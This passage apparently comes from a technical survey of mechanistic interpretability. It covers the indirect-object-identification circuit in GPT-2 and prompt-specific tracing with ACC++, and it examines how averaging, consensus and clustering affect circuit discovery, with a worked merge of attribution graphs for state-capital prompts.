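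|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A difference of 2.118 gives the right name about 89% of the two names' combined probability. Surprisingly, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the 2022 circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path into the duplicate token heads. Mean-ablating all other paths matters little on the original prompts, where only John is repeated. On the altered prompts, it removes the information that Mary is repeated too, so the circuit can only suppress John and almost always gets the answer right. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as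 the second "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The circuit for prompts with two Marys needed ten more connections, all from the second "Mary", and the circuit for prompts with three needed twenty. These circuits reached 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference. They conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads the model uses.

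The three-step algorithm didn't generalise to prompts with two repeated names, because it suppresses repeated names and doesn't specify which of the two the model should choose. Name order may partly explain the choice, since both the model and the new circuit for prompts with two Marys did better when the right name came first. One of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues left the full mechanism for later work.

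### Why a head attends to one name

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) suspected that averaging over templates had merged several mechanisms into one. Their method, ACC++, traces each prompt separately. It also explains why a head attended to one token rather than another, which an ordinary attribution graph takes as given.

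A head's attention from a destination token $d$ to a source token $s$ depends on a score, $x_d^\top\,\Omega\,x_s$. Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix computed from the head's weights. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels:

$$x_d^\top\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

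where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of channel $k$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are its directions at the destination and the source. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the score splits further into contributions from each earlier component through each channel. A *signal* is what one component writes along one channel's direction.

The largest contribution to an attention score doesn't necessarily affect where a head attends, because attention weights depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. One signal adds 5 to every token's score, and another adds 4 to Mary's score alone. Mary gets 86% of the attention. Removing the first signal leaves her share at 86%, while removing the second lowers it to 10%, the same as every other token's.

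ACC++ therefore rates each signal by how much it raises the attention to the chosen token relative to the others. It removes the highest-rated signals first, until the attention weight falls below 2.5 times an even share (25% for ten tokens), and treats the removed signals as the cause of the attention. It does this separately for signals at the destination and at the source.

A trace starts from the heads that directly affect the right name's logit, finds the earlier heads that sent them signals, and repeats this step for each of those heads. It needs only one run of the model and no second prompt for comparison. In separate experiments, removing or strengthening the signals changed the model's performance on the task much more than doing the same to random signals.

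### Comparing circuits across 3,000 prompts

Franco and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The right name comes first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They gave the prompts to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and traced a circuit each time a model completed a prompt correctly.

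They treated each circuit as a set of parts and measured how different two circuits $G$ and $H$ were by their Jaccard distance:

$$d(G,H) = 1 - \frac{|G \cap H|}{|G \cup H|}$$

The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. It depends on what counts as a part. Suppose two circuits each consist of one connection from head 8.6 to head 9.9 (head 6 of layer 8 and head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). The first uses channels 2 and 4, and the second uses channels 4 and 7. If each part is a connection, the distance is 0. If each part is a connection paired with a channel, the circuits share one of three parts, so the distance is 0.67.

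Franco and colleagues tried three kinds of parts in GPT-2, which has 156 heads and MLP blocks, 10,296 possible connections, and 658,944 possible connections with channels. Connections with channels gave the clearest groups.

The grouping starts with every circuit on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their circuits. A set of prompts with similar circuits is called a *prompt family*. Each family's *representative circuit* is the one with the smallest total distance to the others in the family. Because it is an actual trace of one typical prompt, it can't combine steps that never occur together, as a merged graph can, but it can still contain details specific to that prompt.

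The families differed between models. GPT-2's circuits separated clearly by name order. Pythia's grouped mainly by wording, although Pythia and GPT-2 have similar sizes and architectures. Gemma 2's circuits separated only weakly by name order, and the circuits for two prompts with the same wording differed, on average, almost as much as those for any two prompts in the dataset.

The Pythia families differ less than the grouping might suggest. For the wordings "working at the" and "commuting to the", the representative circuits mostly use the same heads with closely matching signals. One difference is that the second wording adds a "to" before the final one, and a Pythia head that responds to repeated names also responds to the repeated "to". This looks like the same procedure applied to a sentence with another repeated word.

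Gemma 2's result is harder to interpret. The model may respond to details that Franco and colleagues didn't track, or the traces may vary for reasons largely unrelated to the computation. ACC++ stops recording signals once attention falls below the threshold, so a small change in strength can put one signal into a circuit and leave another out. The Jaccard distance then counts that as a full difference.

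Franco and colleagues also compared circuits across languages, using 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Gemma 2 and the multilingual model mGPT each used mostly the same heads and MLP blocks in all four languages. When the comparison included channels, however, Gemma 2's circuits grouped by language. They did not group by name order, but mGPT's circuits did.

In Gemma 2, languages with more similar grammar or closer ancestry had more similar circuits. That correlation is based on only four languages, which make six pairs. English is the only one that isn't a Romance language, so a difference between English and the other three could account for much of the correlation.

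### Different signals or different algorithms

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Franco and colleagues wrote that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model". In a later version, they dropped "Highly" from the title and left this statement out of the abstract and main text, but the appendix captions still describe distinct families "rather than a single universal IOI circuit".

Whether GPT-2 chooses the right name with one circuit or several depends on what counts as a circuit. Wang and colleagues defined theirs by its heads, and Franco and colleagues found that prompts with different templates often share heads and MLP blocks. The circuits separate more clearly when a change of channel also counts as a difference, so both teams can be right about GPT-2.

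Franco and colleagues describe an algorithmic difference in how GPT-2 handles the two name orders, based on the signals that reach head 9.9, one of the three name movers. When the right name is second, as in the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at the last token, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right name is first, the matching signals have vaguer labels about parallel or repeated structure.

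These labels come from language models. One model read the passages in which a signal was strongest and wrote a short description. Another judged whether the description fitted each of 20 such passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma 2. This standard is fairly lenient, since the judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 respectively, and guessing would give 50%.

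The "second item" label seems to fit at least one signal, which was also strong on the second of two numbered variables in computer code and on "IRS-2" after "IRS-1". The vaguer labels for the other name order are weaker evidence, because a vague label could describe several mechanisms.

The signals that reach head 9.9 in the two representative circuits have a negative cosine similarity. This sounds like evidence for two algorithms, but one rule could produce it. Suppose that in one channel, the last token carries +1 if the model should choose the second name and −1 if it should choose the first. Each name carries +1 or −1 for its own position. The channel multiplies the two values, so it favours the right name in both orders:

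| Right name | Value at the last token | Value at the first name | Value at the second name | Product for the first name | Product for the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1 | +1 | **+1** | −1 |
| Second | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | **+1** |

The signals in the two orders are exact opposites, but the rule is the same and only one variable's value differs. The measured similarity fits this explanation better than it fits two unrelated mechanisms. A head's channels are at right angles to one another, so signals in entirely different channels would have a similarity of zero. A negative similarity requires at least one channel that both orders use with opposite signs.

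The sign change can't explain the whole difference, because the Jaccard distance ignores signs. GPT-2's circuits would not have separated by name order unless they also used different connections or channels. Some of these differences look like substitutions. For instance, head 3.2 in one representative circuit receives nearly the same signal at the destination as head 4.7 in the other. But head 5.9's signals are nearly identical in both orders, and the model marks the right name as a proper noun in both. GPT-2 may therefore use one rule to choose a name by position but compute the positions in partly different ways.

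An interchange intervention could test this by copying the signal at the last token from a prompt whose right name comes first into a prompt whose right name comes second. If both orders use the same position variable, head 9.9 should switch its attention to the first name, and the model should become more likely to give the wrong answer. If the two orders rely on separate kinds of marking, the copied signal should match neither name.

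In a related experiment in the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. This is good evidence that position is a variable in the algorithm and that the duplicate token and induction heads supply it. But the result is an average over templates, so it could hide a second method that the model uses for only some of them.

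Even if GPT-2 does use two methods, one general explanation could cover both by specifying when each applies. Name order is a plausible condition, and researchers can check it on new sentences. For Gemma 2, neither name order nor wording predicts which signals the model will use on a given prompt. To explain how it handles all prompts, researchers would need to find another condition or describe the computation at a coarser level, where the differences between signals don't matter.

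## Averaging, intersecting and grouping circuits over whole datasets

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the name task by hand, one group of heads at a time. Researchers have since automated the search. A program scores every connection in a model on hundreds of prompts and keeps the connections with the highest average scores. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, the average can combine connections that never work together, so a circuit that describes a whole dataset may not be a general explanation. Two studies from 2026 tested how often this happens and whether these circuits are specific to their tasks.

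### From scores on single prompts to one circuit

Each example is a pair of prompts. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and the corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". Activation patching can measure how much one connection (an *edge*) matters by replacing the value passing along it with the one from the corrupted prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting the three inputs of each attention head separately, and testing each one takes a separate run for every example.

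*Edge attribution patching* estimates all of these effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as an activation changes. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, the estimated rise in the loss is

$$S(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(e)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ is the list of token vectors for the clean prompt, and $\nabla_v L(e)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

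The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose an edge carries the value 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit up to 2 and then stays level. Patching the edge would raise the loss by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

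$$S(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e-e')\right)$$

Here $e'$ is the list of token vectors for the corrupted prompt, and $n$ is usually 5. If the value on the edge changes in equal steps, it passes through 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, where the slopes are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average slope of −0.4 by the change of −4 gives 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

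A typical search then has five steps:

1. Score every edge on each example.
2. Average each edge's scores over all the examples.
3. Rank the edges by the size of their averages. The sign doesn't matter, because an edge that works against the right answer is also part of the mechanism.
4. Keep the top edges, for example the top 5%.
5. Remove any part that has no inputs or no outputs left.

To test the circuit, researchers run the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. They then compute the faithfulness

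$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −1 with every edge corrupted and 2.2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Researchers often accept a circuit at about this level. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and it can fall below 0.

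Hanna and colleagues tried the method on six tasks with GPT-2 small. For verb agreement, circuits found with plain edge attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, and using integrated gradients fixed this. But on the name task, both versions levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching soon exceeded 0.8.

They also found that the overlap between two circuits poorly predicts whether one can do the other's task. One task was to name a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"), and another was to name a capital's country. The circuits for these two tasks had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 in their heads and MLP blocks. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

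Averaging treats an edge's importance as a population mean that researchers estimate from a sample. To test how good this estimate is, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the name task, without using gradients. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. Small changes in the averages can then move edges across the cut-off in step 4, adding them to the circuit or removing them. Changing the sample, the wording or the search settings often produced very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on resampled datasets and reporting how well the circuits agree.

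Resampling shows how reliable an average is, but not why the individual scores differ. They may differ because of noise, because one mechanism handles different values, or because the model uses several mechanisms.

### A toy case with two mechanisms

Suppose a model solves 50 prompts mainly through edge A and another 50 mainly through edge B. A third edge, C, contributes slightly to all 100. Each prompt's circuit contains the edges that score above zero on that prompt.

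| Edge | Score on the first 50 prompts | Score on the other 50 | Average | Share of single-prompt circuits that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% |

If we average the scores and keep the top two edges, we get A and B, which never work together. A *consensus circuit* keeps only the edges that appear in a chosen share of the single-prompt circuits. With a threshold of 75%, it keeps only C. If we first group the prompts by their edge scores, we get one circuit with A and C and another with B and C, which is the correct description.

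If the edges' effects add up, the averaged circuit has a faithfulness of 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 on every prompt, and it would reach 1 if we also kept C. We therefore can't tell from a high score for the averaged circuit whether the model has one mechanism or two. The consensus circuit gets only 0.23, although it contains the one edge common to all the prompts.

Averaging can also lose an edge completely. An edge that scores +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average of zero, even though it matters on every prompt.

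### Circuits found on two tasks at once

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created the toy situation by mixing prompts from different tasks. The tasks were choosing the right name, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists several objects and the labelled box each is in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model couldn't do reliably.

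For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit on 600 prompts from the first task, one on 600 from the second, and one on a mixture with 300 from each. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. In Llama, addition and entity binding gave these results:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
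| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits were almost useless on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore looks like two mechanisms combined rather than a new one that handles both tasks.

Across the ten combinations of model and task pair, no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. The result also appeared in GPT-2 when Rai and colleagues patched each edge directly, so it isn't a side effect of the gradient estimates. But with plain edge attribution patching, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

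Llama has around a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, and it isn't surprising that it can contain two mechanisms. More importantly, the usual test of a circuit doesn't detect this. The mixed circuit even did better on entity binding than the circuit found on entity binding alone (0.70 against 0.60). The search doesn't find the best possible circuit of a given size, so a small difference in faithfulness between two circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

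### Circuits for variants of the same task

A model might use different mechanisms for prompts with the same task label. This is a more practical concern than mixing addition with entity binding, which nobody would normally call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. In the name task, for instance, they used three people instead of two, passive sentences, or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. In entity binding, they changed the number of boxes or where the box in question appears in the list.

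They then took pairs of variants that differed in only one respect and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. When the circuit $C_i$ is tested on the prompts $D_j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

which compares it with the circuit found on the same kind of prompt as the test. A transfer counted as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much the score of an unchanged circuit varied. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. Over the three models, 136 pairs gave these results:

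| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, either one variant's mechanism includes the other's or two different mechanisms partly overlap. Transfer was clearly one-way for entity binding in Qwen. The circuit for questions about the first box in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, whereas the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. But the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, higher than the first box's own circuit (0.80).

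Some of these cases may arise because the search found a better circuit on one dataset than on the other. In GPT-2, the circuit found on prompts in which the right name comes second scored 0.85 on passive sentences, but the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52 there. The passive circuit also did worse on the other prompts, scoring 0.72 against 0.85, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer. The cause could easily be a poor search on passive sentences rather than a separate mechanism. The noise floor doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for variation in the sample of test prompts but not in the search results. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58, hardly more than the median of 0.54 for variants that transferred both ways.

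The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms. When letters replaced names, the circuits failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. This may be because the letter prompts end with the word "Person", which also comes before each candidate letter, so the model could search for what followed "Person" earlier in the text.

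However, three of the seven pairs include a failure that is only weak evidence of a different mechanism. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. The shortfall is just above the noise floor, and the eighth box's circuit still reproduces most of the model's behaviour.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

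Rai and colleagues propose adding one step to the usual search: group the prompts that seem to use similar mechanisms, then find a circuit for each group. Their method starts with each prompt's list of edge scores, which has about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 and a million for Llama:

1. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of its total score, ignoring signs. The list becomes a string of ones and zeros.
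2. Use principal component analysis to summarise each string in 20 numbers.
3. Sort the prompts into a given number of groups with *k-means*, which places a centre for each group, assigns every prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats.
4. Choose the number of groups with the *gap statistic*, which checks how much tighter the groups are than groups made from random data with no structure.
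5. Average the edge scores within each group and find a circuit as usual.

Franco and colleagues' prompt families also group similar traces, but each family is represented by one real trace rather than an average.

The method worked well on mixtures of tasks. Without task labels, it produced seven groups for GPT-2, seven for Qwen and eleven for Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the sequence-completion circuits were faithful on sequences but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all name prompts, and the reverse was true of the name circuits. As a control, the researchers split the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. Each random group contained both tasks, and its circuit was faithful to both.

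The results were weaker on variants of one task. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method put the two variants in mostly separate groups. But only four of these pairs had circuits that clearly covered different variants, and random splits produced a similar boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random splits.

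In these tests, Rai and colleagues also gave the method the correct number of groups, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know. They did this because the gap statistic tends to split a single task into too many groups, with a median of ten when there were only two or three variants. They describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, and someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

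The groups didn't follow every superficial difference in wording, though such differences could separate prompts by their edge scores. In entity binding, replacing the commas between items with full stops didn't change the groups. However, questions about the first and last boxes formed their own groups in both larger models, while those about the middle boxes were mixed together. This suggests that the models process the ends of a list differently from the middle, but it doesn't show how.

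### Recurring parts and task-specific parts

A circuit might also fail to describe a task because most of its parts would appear in the circuit for any other task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with consensus circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice test about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

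For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. A model has between 234 and 1,188 components but more than 200,000 neurons. The consensus circuit $S_P$ contains the units found in at least a share $P$ of the single-prompt circuits $C_i$, and the main results use $P$ = 50%. They measured three properties:

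$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{specificity gap} = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$$

*Reuse* is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, averaged over prompts. *Necessity* compares accuracy after ablating the consensus circuit with accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size and mix of parts. For example, if a model answers every prompt correctly when intact, 20% with the consensus circuit ablated and 80% with the random set ablated, necessity is 0.6. The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

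Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and *relevance patching*. Relevance patching uses a modified gradient that treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants, much as an attribution graph does.

| Measure | Components, integrated gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
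|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components contained the same parts on most prompts, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. When circuits were made of neurons, each mattered much more to its own task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

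Reuse can be high even when prompts don't all share one algorithm. In the toy case, a threshold of 50% puts all three edges in the consensus circuit, so reuse is 100% even though there are two mechanisms. A stricter threshold lowers reuse considerably. With integrated gradients, the components found on every prompt made up an average of 38.5% of a prompt's circuit.

Another problem is that the component results for Gemma 2 2B show little beyond a preference for MLP blocks. Each circuit has 24 components, about 22 of which are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. If those 22 were chosen at random, each block would appear in about 85% of the circuits and pass the threshold, so reuse would be about 92%. The measured values were between 91% and 100%. The preference for MLP blocks also explains the overlap between tasks. In the Gemma models, circuits for any two tasks shared most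 of their components, and those for Boolean logic and the name task could be identical.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, and one of the three heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. This usually damaged other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. Addition was an exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

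Reuse can also be high before a model has learned a task. In OLMo-2-1B, whose developers released copies from different stages of training, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still close to chance. Parts that recur on every prompt may therefore just be ones the model needs to process that kind of text.

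Sparse-autoencoder features did not combine the advantages of components and neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size, but their mean reuse was only 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Feature splitting, where a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones, didn't seem to be the main reason for the low reuse, because an autoencoder four times as large gave similar reuse on the three tasks tested.

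A consensus can miss features that the model needs on individual prompts, as it did in the name task. Ablating the 256 features found on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features divided the probability of the right name by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

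The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods gave component circuits with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 and neuron circuits with a similarity of 0.16, whereas integrated gradients gave component circuits with a similarity of 0.56 for two *different* tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from the direction of patching, since relevance patching estimated the effect of putting clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda's example of parts that must work together showed that the two directions can find different parts of one mechanism.

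Even so, calling either circuit *the* circuit for the task requires an argument for preferring its scoring method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two circuits both achieve perfect accuracy on the name task but share only 4.1% of their parts. It criticises much circuit research for assuming that each function has a single privileged mechanism.

### Can an averaged circuit be an algorithm?

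A faithful averaged circuit is evidence that certain connections are enough to reproduce most of a model's performance on a certain set of prompts. This can narrow the search for an algorithm. But a list of connections doesn't specify what any of them computes. It also doesn't specify which of them work together, and the results on mixed tasks show that faithfulness can't determine this. If most of the parts also appear in circuits for unrelated tasks, the list may not even distinguish how the model does this task from how it processes text in general.

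Averaging over prompts can reasonably be defended as a first step that helps researchers choose what to examine. Wang and colleagues used it this way, inferring their algorithm from further experiments on what each group of heads does rather than from the list of 26 heads alone. This defence doesn't apply to papers that stop at the faithfulness score. The later experiments by Wang and colleagues also averaged over prompts, so they could merge two mechanisms just as the search could.

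A stronger reply is that an algorithm can have branches, just as one explanation of the name task could cover two methods. On this view, the averaged circuit should include every branch, and grouping only separates them. But a merged circuit doesn't show what condition determines which branch is used. A researcher would still have to propose one, such as "the question is about the last box", and test it on new prompts.

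Li and Subramani suggest that overlap between tasks may be a real property of models rather than a failure of the search. A model that learned general methods for retrieving and comparing information would use the same parts for many tasks, which might be why it can handle new ones. Their results fit this view, but they would fit equally well if every task needed the same MLP blocks for unrelated reasons. Showing that two tasks share an algorithm requires evidence about what the shared parts compute in each task.

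Low reuse of neurons and features is weaker evidence against a general algorithm than it may seem, because different values of an algorithm's variables can activate different units. If one prompt is about Mary and another is about Frodo, the features that carry the right name should differ even if the procedure is identical. Similarly, each of the ten position features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count covers only part of a line, so a strict consensus over all positions would discard all ten. Averaging the activations over all positions would also fail, because it would reduce the whole curve to a single point. Gurnee and colleagues recovered the curve by computing a separate average for each character count.

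## State capitals: merging feature graphs from different prompts

Combining attribution graphs from different prompts requires matching features by role rather than by identity, because keeping only the features that appear in every graph discards any feature that represents just one value of a variable. Several teams have studied prompts like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin".

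### Two steps and a shortcut

A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could instead have memorised that "Austin" follows this kind of sentence about Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both methods in the attribution graph. Features for "Dallas" activate features related to Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, bypassing the Texas features.

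To test the graph, the researchers inhibited each group of features in Claude by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote capitals, Claude's answers were no longer capitals.

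The best evidence for the middle step came from a second prompt, which asks about Oakland instead of Dallas. Its graph has the same layout, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, the model output "Sacramento". The two-step procedure predicts this answer, whereas a model that relied on the shortcut alone would still have output "Austin". Swaps with other places also worked, although some swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger activations.

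The two traces give us a candidate for a general procedure, which is to find the state and then name its capital. But a person had to notice that the Texas features in one graph and the California features in the other play the same role.

### Why the graphs don't line up

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token position. If we replace "Dallas" with "Fort Wayne", every later token shifts to a later position, so the same feature on the word "is" counts as a different node. We can fix this by counting positions from the end of the prompt, or by ignoring positions, which risks merging two different uses of one feature.

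It's harder to match features that represent different values of a variable, such as the Texas and California features.

*Feature splitting*, where several narrow features replace one broad one, adds differences unrelated to the procedure. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" had no active feature in common. They also found that features became less general as the transcoder grew, but a smaller transcoder would capture less of the model's computation. *Feature absorption* is a related problem in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one's range, leaving, for instance, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A merged graph that used this feature would have a gap at those two cities even if the model treated them like any others.

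Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping features by hand into supernodes. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three promote the same later features, so they form one supernode. A researcher might group features that activate on similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections, depending on the claim. The members of a supernode should generally promote one another and push later features in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors and by their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

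### A merge by hand

Suppose we have these simplified graphs, with invented features:

| Role | Dallas graph | Oakland graph |
|---|---|---|
| City in the prompt | D1 | O1 |
| State that contains it | T1, T2 | C1 |
| The word "capital" | K1 | K1 |
| Promote names of capitals | P1 | P2 |
| Promote the answer | A1 | S1 |

In the Dallas graph, D1 feeds T1, T2 and A1. T1 also feeds T2, K1 feeds P1, and T1, T2 and P1 all feed A1. In the Oakland graph, O1 feeds C1, K1 feeds P2, and C1 and P2 both feed S1.

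If we merge the two graphs by feature identity, only one of the ten features, K1, appears in both, and they share no connections. Their intersection therefore can't explain any answer. Their union contains all ten features and twelve connections, but it only places the two traces side by side and gives no prediction for a prompt about Miami.

To merge by role, we first replace each group of features with one node. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of a connection from group $S$ to group $T$ as

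$$A_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} e_t \sum_{s\in S} A'_{s\to t}}{\sum_{t\in T} e_t}$$

where $A'_{s\to t}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $e_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose T1 gets 60% of its input from D1 and nothing from T2, while T2 gets 30% from D1 and 50% from T1. The connection from the city to the state then has strength (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.5. T2 counts for less because half of its input comes from within the group.

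The merged graph has five roles and five connections. Four are in both graphs: city to state, "capital" to names of capitals, state to answer, and names of capitals to answer. The fifth, directly from city to answer, is only in the Dallas graph. We now have a procedure that could apply to Miami.

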